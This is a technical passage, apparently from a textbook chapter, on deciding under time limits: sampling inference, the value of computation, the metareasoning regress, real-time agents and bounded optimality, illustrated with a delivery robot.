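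*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that relying on a single predicted interruption time is fragile. If the interruption comes slightly earlier than predicted, the current run has not finished and the agent has to use the previous one, which had only a quarter of the time. With a probability distribution over interruption times, the agent can get an expected factor of at most about 2.77 while keeping the worst case at 4. For the least favourable distribution, small errors in the prediction make the result only slightly worse. A delivery robot that can only roughly estimate its distance to the crossing would therefore do better with a distribution than with a single predicted time.

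### Answering queries by sampling

A program can answer many queries by simulating the world model. It first draws a value for each variable that has no parents, using the probabilities in that variable's table, then follows the arrows and draws each remaining variable given the values of its parents. In the robot's first network, it draws a pedestrian with probability 0.1 and glare with probability 0.3. If it gets glare and no pedestrian, it then draws an alarm with probability 0.25. The resulting complete state is one sample. The share of samples with an alarm estimates the probability of an alarm. The program can stop after any number of samples, so it needs no schedule to be interruptible.

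An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For n independent samples and any margin ε,

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To have an error below 0.05 with at least 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when ε is 0.05:

2e^(−0.005n) ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 738

About 740 samples are therefore enough, whatever the size of the model, because each sample contributes a single "yes" or "no" to the estimate however many variables it contains. A larger model only makes each sample slower to draw. With 1,000 variables, 740 samples take about 740,000 table look-ups, which a computer that does a billion per second finishes in less than a millisecond. Exact elimination on a model of that size with treewidth 30 would take the same computer 36 minutes.

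Each additional sample narrows the margin by less than the one before, however. Because the margin is squared, making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples, or about 74,000 for a margin of 0.005.

### When the evidence is rare

The 740 samples are for a query without evidence. The simplest way to include evidence is rejection sampling, which discards every sample that conflicts with the agent's observations. After an alarm, the robot can use only the samples that contain an alarm, about 16 per cent of them, so it needs about 4,600 draws to get 740 usable samples.

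If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, the sampler needs about 740 million draws. That takes more than 12 minutes at a million draws per second, a reasonable speed for the model with 1,000 variables. The robot can make 100,000 draws in its tenth of a second, and there is about a 90% chance that none will match the evidence.

Ordinary events can produce evidence this rare. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and so does any particular set of readings from 20 independent sensors that are each equally likely to show "on" or "off". A robot with many sensors will nearly always have observed something very improbable.

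Likelihood weighting avoids throwing samples away. The program fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws only the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the observations given the values of their parents. This works well for the 20 sensors if their readings are about equally probable whatever the hidden state is. It fails when the evidence points to a state that was very unlikely beforehand. Suppose one robot in a million has a brake fault that always turns on a warning light. The light also comes on in one in a billion robots without the fault. Once the light is on, the fault is almost certain. But the program still draws the fault only about once in a million samples, and until it does, all its samples show working brakes.

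Dagum and Chavez report that both methods take exponential time when the observations are rare. Their method walks randomly through only the complete states that fit the evidence, so it never has to reject a sample. At each step, the program picks an unobserved variable and either changes its value or leaves it alone, with probabilities that depend on how likely the two resulting states are. Over a long walk, the fraction of steps spent in each state is close to that state's probability given the evidence. They also break a small probability into a product of factors that are each at least one half, so that a rare answer doesn't need more samples than a common one.

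However, each sample takes much longer to draw, because the walk has to continue until its starting point no longer matters. The proven limit on the running time grows with the fourth power of a measure of dependence between variables. For a value of 90, the fourth power is about 66 million. This limit covers the worst case, and a real walk may need far fewer steps, but a robot with a deadline has no easy way to know whether it will. Other sampling methods also have weaknesses, as they must if guaranteed approximation is NP-hard.

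### How good an answer a decision needs

An agent choosing between two actions only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability is on. With the robot's utilities, the threshold is 0.02, and after an alarm the probability of a pedestrian is 0.54. By Hoeffding's bound, seven samples that fit the evidence are enough to tell these apart with 95 per cent confidence.

Without an alarm, the probability is about 0.0155, and the same bound requires about 90,000 samples. A better approximation, which accounts for the lower variance of estimates of small probabilities, gives about 3,000. But a mistake here lowers expected utility by only about 0.2, compared with 26 after an alarm. The decisions that need the most samples to get right tend to be those where a mistake lowers expected utility least.

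Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, worked out how few samples an agent can manage with. Their agent chooses between two options, exactly one of which is right, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. The better option is right with probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The agent can't calculate p, but it can sample from its beliefs about the traffic. It draws k samples, with k odd to avoid ties, and picks the option that most of them favour.

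Let q be the probability that most samples favour the better option. The agent then makes the right choice with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p, and the formula becomes p² + (1 − p)². Its average over all values of p from 0.5 to 1 is 2/3. With three samples, q is 3p² − 2p³ and the average is 0.70. An agent that knew p exactly would always pick the better option and be right with probability p, which averages 0.75.

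| Samples | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.74 |
| Perfect knowledge of p | 0.75 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible gain from thinking. More samples help most when p is around 0.7, because even perfect knowledge helps little when p is near 0.5, and the first sample is nearly always right when p is near 1.

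Vul and colleagues then assume that sampling takes time that the agent could spend on further decisions. Suppose a right choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and an action takes as long as drawing five samples. An agent that draws one sample gains 1/3 on average every six units of time, or 0.056 per unit. With three samples it gains 0.4 every eight units, or 0.050 per unit. They find that one sample is best whenever the action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. If mistakes lose nothing and an action takes no longer than a sample, the agent earns more by guessing without sampling. Stopping early when the first samples agree hardly changes the best average number of samples. With 32 options instead of two, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times, though the best number rises to as many as 75 when sampling is very fast relative to the action.

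The mathematics is correct, but two of its assumptions limit what it implies for an agent with a deadline. First, it assumes the agent maximizes reward per unit of time over a long series of decisions. A robot that has a tenth of a second for one decision and nothing else to compute gains nothing by stopping after the first sample. Second, it assumes each sample is an exact, independent draw from the probabilities given the evidence, which Vul and colleagues expect to be rather slow to produce. When the evidence has a probability of one in a million, rejection sampling takes a million draws on average to produce one such sample.

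### Whether people decide from a few samples

*One and Done?* is mainly about human thought. Psychologists had found that people's judgments often match ideal Bayesian reasoning on average, but not individually. In one study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a cake's total baking time if it had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction, but individual answers were distributed much like actual baking times. In experiments where people sorted objects into two categories, Noah Goodman and colleagues found that the average response fitted a model that weighs every possible rule, while each person seemed to use only one or a few rules. Both results would be expected if each person drew one or two samples and based their answer on them.

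Mozer, Pashler and Homaei suggest that each person may remember only a few cakes, so the distribution would appear in the group's pooled answers even though no single person knows it. The baking data alone can't distinguish this explanation from sampling. Vul and colleagues reply that two guesses by the same person become less alike as more time passes between them, which would be odd if each person had a fixed and limited set of memories. This is some evidence for sampling, though people might also recall different cakes on different days.

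If people do sample, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the better option. The estimates rose with the amount of money at stake, with a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.81), which is fairly strong for such a mixed set of studies. But nobody observed the samples, and greater attention would also explain why people chose the better option more consistently when more money was at stake.

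### Rare disasters

The case for taking only a few samples assumes that all mistakes are about equally bad. Vul and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. An agent that imagines a single outcome will miss the fatal one five times out of six, and an agent that imagines three will still miss it 58 per cent of the time.

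The same thing can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose the probability of a pedestrian is 0.05. Driving on has an expected utility of −2.5 and braking has a utility of −1, so the robot should brake. If it draws one sample, it sees an empty lane 95 per cent of the time and drives on, so its expected loss is 2.4. Three samples reduce the loss only to 2.3, and reducing it to 1.2 takes about 40. An agent needs about 3/p samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once, which is 30,000 samples for a disaster with a probability of one in 10,000.

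Vul and colleagues suggest that the agent sample high-stakes states more often than their probability warrants, then correct for this when it adds up the utilities. The robot could sample a pedestrian half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time, and count each one at a tenth of its usual weight. Each sampled pedestrian then contributes −5 instead of −50, so one pedestrian in three samples is enough to bring the average below −1 and make the robot brake. It fails to brake only if all three samples show an empty lane, which happens one time in eight. Its expected loss is again 1.2, with three samples instead of 40.

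*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* applies the idea to people, who tend to overestimate the frequency of extreme events that come easily to mind. The paper proposes that this tendency, which psychologists usually consider an error, may be a rational use of limited time. A more basic limitation of the method for the robot is that its designer has to know beforehand which states are disastrous, and the program has to be able to draw them on purpose. Any disaster the designer didn't think of will turn up in the samples only as often as its probability allows.

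## Deciding when to stop computing

An agent with an anytime algorithm still has to decide when to interrupt it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the problem with a program whose answer improves with time while the benefit of acting falls at a steady rate. The agent does best if it computes for about 2.5 units of time and then acts. If it computes for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess. These numbers are invented, and a real agent typically doesn't know how much better its answer will get, so it has to estimate how much more computing would help before doing any.

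### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected gain from possibly changing the chosen action, less the cost of the time:

value = (expected utility of the action chosen afterwards) − (expected utility of the action the agent would choose now) − (cost of the time)

Take an agent that can choose action A, which is worth 5, or action B, which is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and 2.5 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, so the agent would now choose A. If it first finds out what B is really worth, it will choose B one time in five and get 10, and otherwise choose A and get 5:

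0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

Finding out is therefore worth 1, minus whatever the agent loses by the delay. The agent should find out if that loss is less than 1, and should otherwise take A at once.

The gain from further computation comes entirely from cases where it changes the agent's choice. If B could never be worth more than 4.9, the agent would gain nothing by calculating B's exact value, however uncertain that value was.

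For the same reason, computing can be worth more when danger is less likely. After an alarm, the delivery robot brakes and loses 1. If further analysis could establish for certain whether a pedestrian was there, the robot would brake only when necessary and lose 0.54 on average, a gain of 0.46. Without an alarm, the robot drives on with an expected loss of 0.78. Certainty would reduce that to about 0.02, a gain of 0.76. The gain is smaller after an alarm because braking already limits the loss to 1.

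Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information to computation. That year, I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way to control search in chess.

### Looking one step ahead

A computation may be worth running only because of the computations that can follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the full value of a computation as the expected improvement from running it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the whole sequence. Calculating this value requires planning all the later computations too.

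Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed an approximation that takes much less computation: it values each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* describes a program for the board game Othello that used this approximation to always run the search step with the highest estimated value. The program easily beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both evaluated positions with the same function. Russell and Wefald also showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general.

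The one-step rule fails when no single computation can change the agent's choice but several together can. Suppose that evaluating B takes two steps, each costing 0.1. The first step has a 0.2 probability of ruling out the value of 10; otherwise, it raises the probability of that value to 0.25. The second step then determines whether B is worth 10. Even after a favourable first step, B is worth only 4.4 on average, so the agent would still choose A. Under the one-step rule, the first step therefore has a value of −0.1, and the agent stops. An agent that looked further ahead would take the first step and, if the result was favourable, the second. It would gain 1 on average at an expected cost of 0.18.

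An agent that learns by random simulation has the same problem. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time, while the other succeeds either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. Suppose success is worth 1 and each simulation deducts 0.005. If the first simulation succeeds, the option's estimated chance of success rises to 5/9. Another success would only confirm the choice, and a failure would make the two options equal, so no single further simulation can make the agent switch. The one-step rule stops there, with an average net gain of 0.023. With these values, the best policy continues until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average and raises the average net gain to 0.032.

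Hay and colleagues proved that an optimal policy keeps computing whenever the one-step rule does. The rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. It is right to stop if it would also stop in every state that further computation could reach.

They also proved that an optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. Perfect information is worth about 0.083 in the simulation example, so the limit is about 17. This limit applies only to the average, and a single run can exceed it. A pair of simulations gives one success and one failure with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, which leaves the agent where it started, and this can happen any number of times in a row. An agent that must act by a fixed time therefore needs to include the time left in its calculation.

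The agent must also decide what to compute. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, in each case with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Computing the exact value of either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should examine the first option before the second, which gives an expected net result of 1.05 instead of 1.01. If the known option is worth 1, it should start with the second, which gives 1.20 instead of 1.14. No method that scores each option separately can reverse the order in this way.

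Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate with rules designed for slot machines. Hay and colleagues object that a losing pull on a slot machine costs money, whereas a simulated loss takes the same computing time as a simulated win. A program that uses these rules neglects moves that look poor and has no way to decide when to stop simulating.

### Choosing what to compute takes time too

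Reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop is called metareasoning. It seems to lead to an infinite regress:

1. An agent that can't run every useful computation before its deadline has to choose among them.
2. To choose well, it has to work out what each computation is worth.
3. Working that out is itself a computation, and takes time.
4. The agent therefore has to choose whether to work it out and for how long, and premises 1 to 3 apply to that choice as well.

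If all four premises hold, the agent can't choose well at any level unless it has already chosen well at the level above, and there is no highest level to start from.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) expresses the regress as a series of costs. An agent looking for the best policy should subtract the cost of evaluating each policy, C, from the policy's utility, U, and maximize U − C. But evaluating U − C has its own cost, C′, so the agent should maximize U − C − C′, and so on. The paper concludes that metareasoning is not an adequate model of bounded rationality, though it can describe parts of complex decisions, such as allocating resources beforehand.

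I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as optimally deciding what to compute before acting. This standard is useful for judging an agent from outside, but an agent that tried to meet it by calculation would need time for that calculation. Deciding how much time to spend on it would take a further calculation, which starts a regress.

The economist Barton Lipman formalized the regress in 1991. He modelled an agent that is unsure which option is best, unsure which method would best settle that question, and so on without end. He gave conditions under which this hierarchy has a consistent solution, with a choice that is optimal given the agent's beliefs about its options and methods. The result shows that deciding how to decide need not be incoherent, but it doesn't give an agent a procedure it could finish before a deadline.

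*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that if a planning program runs in polynomial time, the metareasoning problem for it can also be solved in polynomial time. However, metareasoning is appreciably harder than the planning it is meant to control. Dividing the agent's time between the two is harder still, so the paper turns to approximations.

### How hard it is to choose well

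In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm studied three choices that most metareasoning systems must make in some form.

One question is how to divide computing time between several problems. Suppose a newspaper company receives its orders by midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default route for each city and can save money by improving it. In this example, the most it can save in five hours is 2.5, for instance by working for three hours on one city and two on another. With a sixth hour it could save 4, by abandoning that plan and spending all six hours on the third city.

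Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save. The difficulty comes from programs that run for some time before their answers start to improve. Choosing which of them to start is like choosing which items to pack in a knapsack with a weight limit. If every program had diminishing returns from the start, the company could find the best division in polynomial time.

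The company can still solve its problem quickly, because knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers in them are very large. If the company measures its five hours in whole minutes, a program can find the best way to split the 300 minutes among three cities in fewer than a million steps. It works out the best split between two cities and then adds the third.

An agent also has to choose which actions to evaluate. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig. It has five hours, and testing takes two hours for gold, three for silver and two for copper. The best plan is to test for silver, then test for gold if the result is positive and for copper if it is negative. With their probabilities and values, this plan raises the robot's expected utility from 1.5 to about 2.3. They proved that finding the best initial test is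 NP-hard, even when each action allows at most one test, each test has two possible results, and every final value is −1, 0 or 1.

The remaining problem, choosing tests that reveal the state of the world, is NP-hard under a natural restriction and PSPACE-hard in general. Choosing what to compute can therefore be as hard as planning under partial observation, so an agent can't assume that metareasoning will be easier than the reasoning it controls. But these results are about finding the best computations in the worst case, and an agent may manage with a reasonable choice most of the time.

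### Ways out of the regress

Premise 2 is the easiest to reject. An agent can choose its computations well without calculating their value at the time, if it already has a good rule. The delivery robot, for example, might analyse each image for 0.08 seconds and then act. Its designer had to choose that figure, but could take months to do so, and the robot can then use it for millions of decisions. Evolution or training could also supply such a rule. Bounded optimality, which judges a whole program by how well it performs on a given machine, avoids the regress similarly.

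Metareasoning can also take so little time that another level would not be worth adding. If the robot spends 1 of its 100 milliseconds deciding how long to compute, a perfect decision about whether to spend that millisecond could save at most 1 per cent of its time. Muppidi and colleagues rely on this when they train a small network to decide how long a planning program should run, because the network needs orders of magnitude less computation than the planning.

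This reply limits the time wasted on metareasoning, but not the harm from a bad estimate. If a network takes a millisecond to estimate how long the agent should think, and the estimate is wrong, the agent may lose far more than a millisecond. More metareasoning might have corrected the error. Designers have to test whether a quick rule is good enough for each agent and environment.

The regress shows that no agent can justify every computation by an earlier one. At some level, it has to act on a rule it hasn't evaluated. That rule may still be a good one, so the regress limits how far an agent can justify its own computations more than how well it can perform.

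### Choosing a program without knowing how it will run

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) treats the agent's decision as a choice of Turing machine. The agent's utility depends on the machine's output and on its complexity, such as its running time, which may vary with the input.

In their main example, the agent can say whether a given number below 2⁴⁰ is prime, or it can pass. It gains 10 for a correct answer and 1 for passing, and it loses 10 if its machine takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million).

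The agent has to choose a machine without knowing for certain whether the number is prime, how long each machine will take, or how accurate each one is. If it could choose after learning the number, the best choice for a prime would be the machine that prints "prime" and halts.

Halpern and colleagues represent these doubts with a probability distribution over states of nature. In some states, a machine halts within a million steps when in fact it doesn't, or a number is prime when it isn't. These states are mathematically impossible, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation can't rule them out. By including them, the model does not assume logical omniscience.

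Say the agent is sure that a machine gives correct answers, but thinks it has only a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. A late answer is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the expected utility of running the machine is

2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 6.7

which is better than passing. The agent should pass only if it thinks the chance of finishing in time is below one in ten.

In an earlier version of the example, an agent wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and wins $1 for passing. Halpern and colleagues expect many agents to pass on all but simple numbers. But only about 4 per cent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if the number is random, an agent that says "not prime" without any arithmetic will win about $925 on average. Passing makes sense only if about half the numbers are prime and the agent has no useful test. Before comparing programs, an agent should therefore check what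 it can earn with no computation.

The model can assign a dollar value to information that speeds up a calculation. Halpern and colleagues describe a secret worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The agent learns nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, so in standard decision theory they are worthless. But if the agent has one day and can try a million combinations per second, it has about an 8 per cent chance of opening the safe in time without those digits. With them, it needs about a second, so they are worth about $920,000.

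In the model, sensible agents will also sometimes ignore evidence. If each piece takes some effort to absorb, an agent should stop reading once another piece is unlikely to be worth it. Two agents who stop when one side leads by two points may therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is one point for "yes" followed by two for "no". An agent that starts one point in favour of "yes" stops after the first point and believes "yes", while an agent that starts one point in favour of "no" reads everything and believes "no". Halpern and colleagues suggest that human first-impression bias and belief polarization might arise this way.

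Their agent still chooses its Turing machine by maximizing expected utility, and the model doesn't ordinarily penalize the agent for that calculation. Halpern and colleagues do allow the penalty for using a machine to include the difficulty of finding it. This would account for part of the search, but the agent would still have to compare the machines, so the model doesn't remove the regress.

### Acting on time with slow computations

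Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward, usually in an environment that waits for each action. In real-time reinforcement learning, the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. Simon Ramstedt and Christopher Pal formalized this in 2019 by giving the agent exactly one timestep to compute each action. Later researchers allowed longer delays, and some have let the agent choose the delay.

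Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, examined what happens when a neural network needs much longer than one timestep. They divide the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible play, into three parts:

regret = regret from learning + regret from inaction + regret from delay

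Learning regret comes from having to explore and would occur even if the game paused for each decision. Inaction regret comes from the frames in which the agent has no action ready and the environment applies the fallback. If a game advances 60 times a second and the agent needs a sixth of a second per action, the environment applies the fallback in nine of every ten frames. In the worst case, this loss continues at the same rate no matter how much the agent learns.

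Their remedy is to run several copies of the network at staggered times. If one calculation takes ten frames, ten copies that start one frame apart will deliver an action on every frame. The starts must be staggered because copies that started together would also finish together, and all but one of their actions would be wasted. In their tests, the number of copies needed grew roughly in proportion to the calculation time.

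Each action is still a response to a situation ten frames old. Riemer and colleagues show that in the worst case, the regret from this delay is at least proportional to

1 − pⁿ

for each action, where n is the number of timesteps the calculation takes. To find p, take the probability of the likeliest next state for every combination of state and action, and pick the lowest. In a fully predictable environment, p is 1 and the delay costs nothing. With n = 10, the expression is about 0.10 if p is 0.99, and 0.65 if p is 0.9.

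They tested the method on simulated Game Boy and Atari games that ran at normal speed. In *Tetris*, agents with a single copy of the network did no better than random play once the network had a million parameters. Staggered agents did much better, even with networks of about a billion parameters. In *Krull*, which is fairly predictable, large staggered networks beat the human score despite the delay. In *Boxing*, where the opponent behaves very randomly, agents struggled to keep up with human players. This difference fits the formula, but the tests covered only three Atari games. Each copy also had its own processor core, so the results show what is possible with plenty of hardware.

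If each calculation takes 0.15 seconds, three staggered processors could give the delivery robot a new command every 0.05 seconds. But the first command to account for a newly visible pedestrian would still come 0.15 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, too late for the robot to stop within 11 metres.

### Running a fast and a slow model together

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three games that continue while the model reasons. The agent crosses a road in *Freeway*, collects food that soon disappears in *Snake*, and cooks with a partner who acts independently in *Overcooked*. If the model has no action ready, the agent by default keeps moving in the same direction in *Freeway* and *Snake*, and stands still in *Overcooked*. The paper measures time in tokens, and the game advances after every 4,000 to 32,000 of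 them.

Wen and colleagues ran each of three agents 32 times in each setting and scaled the scores from 0 to 1. A reactive agent answered within every step. A planning agent reasoned without a time limit and then carried out its plan. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both kinds of model in parallel, and its fast model could read the slow one's unfinished reasoning before choosing an action.

| Agent | Easiest games | Hardest games | Lowest time pressure | Highest time pressure |
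|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 | 0.15 | not affected | not affected |
| Planning | – | – | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Cutting off a reasoning model at a fixed number of tokens worked badly. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that gave short answers to begin with, because, like a one-shot program, it usually produced no action when interrupted.

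Wen and colleagues then repeated the test with a real clock, and AgileThinker again scored highest in all three games. However, each game step lasted six minutes, far too slow for a driver or a player to call real time. AgileThinker also runs two models at once, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Schneider and colleagues tested the same two-model design at a much faster pace, with a smaller model and only 50 to 400 tokens per step. It earned an average of 18 per cent of the possible reward on a kind of task it had not been trained on. The design seems to need a fast model that can play reasonably well in the time available.

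### Fixed or chosen thinking time

Muppidi and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether an agent should choose how long to compute. Their planner simulates possible sequences of moves, and its choices improve with more simulations. In *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Snake*, the agent can plan for one to four frames, and a small network called the gate chooses the number based on the state of the game. While the agent plans, a fast policy that takes about 2 milliseconds supplies an action for every frame. The planner's action takes effect on the last frame.

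The other two games are timed versions of *Hex* and *Go*. The board does not change while the player computes, but each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the fast policy plays the remaining moves.

Muppidi and colleagues compared the gate with agents that always used the same thinking time, and averaged the results over 100 games:

| Game | Best fixed thinking time | Gate |
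|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| *Tetris* | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| *Snake* | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Timed *Hex* | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Timed *Go* | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every agent ran an average of 32 simulations per frame, so the gate's gain came from choosing when to plan for longer. Agents that chose their thinking time at random did worse than agents with a fixed one, so varying the time doesn't help by itself. In the timed games, the gate also beat hand-made rules, including one that saved most of the time for the middle of the game.

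The gain of about 10 per cent in *Pac-Man* and *Snake* is modest. The 65 per cent gain in *Tetris* is harder to judge, because an appendix lists a return of 69 for the same planner with a fixed delay of four frames, well above the gate's 45.6. The 69 is the best result from a range of settings, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap leaves some doubt about how strong the fixed agents in the main test were.

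The gate's choices show why a fixed planning time does poorly. In *Tetris*, the best fixed time was three frames, but the gate never chose three. It acted after one frame when the board was nearly empty and usually planned for two or four when it was crowded. In *Pac-Man*, it acted quickly when a ghost was near and planned for longest when the ghosts were far away. A crowded *Tetris* board and a nearby ghost are both dangerous, but the ghost will catch a player who spends too long planning.

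The gate also worked without retraining when the game and the planner ran on separate processors in real time. At nine frames per second, its scores stayed close to those in simulation, although the slowest type of processor missed deadlines at the highest frame rates. An important limitation is that the planner used a perfect simulator of each game, including the actions the fast policy would take while the planner ran, whereas a robot at a crossing has no such simulator for pedestrians.

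Schneider and colleagues compared fixed and chosen thinking times for a language model playing a game. They trained one copy with a fixed limit on its reasoning, so that it always acted before the game advanced. A second copy could choose how long to reason while the game continued, and a third trained in a game that paused while it reasoned. The table gives the percentage of games each copy won in an unfamiliar version of *Frogger*, where a frog must cross a busy road and return.

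| Tokens per game step | Trained in a game that waits | Fixed limit | Chosen thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

At 400 tokens, the fixed limit did slightly better, since it left enough time for nearly every decision. At 50 tokens, the copy trained in a game that waits lost every game because a car hit the frog while the copy was still reasoning. The copy with the fixed limit always acted in time but made a fatal move in 76 per cent of games. The copy that chose its own thinking time lost 19 per cent of its games by acting too late and 12 per cent by moving badly.

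However, the copies also differed in other ways. The copy that chose its own thinking time saw new game states while still reasoning, and it trained on a game that gradually sped up. In *Snake*, at 100 tokens per step, a copy trained in real time without these features earned 54 per cent of the possible reward on familiar tasks. Showing it new states raised this to 57 per cent, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 90 per cent.

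## The best program for a given machine and deadline

Researchers can compare two *Tetris* programs by their scores over many games, without knowing whether each decision to keep planning was right. Russell and Subramanian base a standard of rationality on such comparisons. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, on average over the environments it may face.

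### Four standards of rationality

They compare bounded optimality with three older standards:

| Standard | What has to be the best possible | A chess program that met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action, at every moment | would always move in the best way, allowing for the clock |
| Calculative rationality | The action that the program eventually returns | would find the best move, however long it took |
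| Metalevel rationality | The computations behind each action, and the action | would search exactly those positions that lead to the best move it can find in time |
| Bounded optimality | The program | would score at least as well as any other program on the same computer |

A perfectly rational agent may be ignorant or mistaken, because its expected utilities depend on its own beliefs. But it must act on those beliefs without delay, and calculating an expected utility takes time, so no real agent can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments.

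Calculative rationality requires a program to eventually return the action that was right when it started calculating, but sets no deadline. Russell and Subramanian's slow chess program meets this standard, even though it ignores a percept showing that it has lost on time, the fall of the flag on the chess clock. Many AI researchers hoped to start with a program like this and speed it up until it was good enough. Russell and Subramanian suspect, without proof, that such programs are poor starting points.

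Metalevel rationality accounts for the time computation takes, but choosing the right computations takes time too, which leads to the regress of metareasoning. An agent that considers only its current decision has no good reason to settle for a second-best choice of computations, but its designer does, because a program that wastes a little time on one decision may still be the best program for all the decisions it will have to make.

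### Optimizing over programs

The formal definition starts with a set of environments, a probability for each, and a utility function that scores the whole history of the world. Let V(f) be the expected utility of an agent function f over these environments. The two standards are then:

- perfect rationality: maximize V(f) over all agent functions f
- bounded optimality: maximize V(Agent(l, M)) over all programs l that the machine M can run

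The best agent function and the best program maximize the same quantity, but only the program is feasible on M by definition. A best program also always exists, because only finitely many programs fit in a machine's memory. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds 67,108,864 bits, so at most 2^67,108,864 different programs fit in it, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules.

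The utility function is part of the designer's problem, but the program need not contain it or a world model. The delivery robot's exact program never brakes before its deadline, so it loses 0.1 × 50 = 5 per crossing on average. A program that always brakes loses 1. The best of the three for the robot's machine brakes whenever the alarm sounds and not otherwise. It loses 0.81 and calculates no probabilities.

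Economists and game theorists had already studied agents with limited computing power. Herbert Simon studied agents that stop deliberating once they find an option above a preset level, although his work mostly describes how people and firms behave. Abraham Neyman's 1985 theorem on the repeated prisoner's dilemma is closer to bounded optimality. In each round of this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. If the number of rounds is fixed and the players have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a player with too few states cannot count the rounds, so it cannot plan to betray its partner in the last one. Neyman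 limited memory rather than speed, but he too optimized over programs instead of actions.

### Three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program for one simple kind of agent. The agent has a set of procedures, each with a known running time and quality, where quality is the expected reward for acting on the procedure's recommendation immediately. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished. The world then resets, so one decision does not affect the next.

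Their example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Time costs 0.05 per second | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | **0.50** | 0.25 | **0.25** |
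| 7-second procedure | 0 | **0.35** | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.20 | 0 | **0.25** |

With a fixed deadline, the best program is always the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, because running anything before it only uses up time.

With a fixed time cost, utility falls by the same amount every second, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. The best program is again a single procedure, the one whose quality minus total time cost is highest. At 0.05 per second, the 7-second procedure is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. None of the three would be worth running if the time cost exceeded 0.1 per second. Russell and Subramanian note that a fixed time cost can only be an approximation, because utility has a finite range and so can't keep falling forever.

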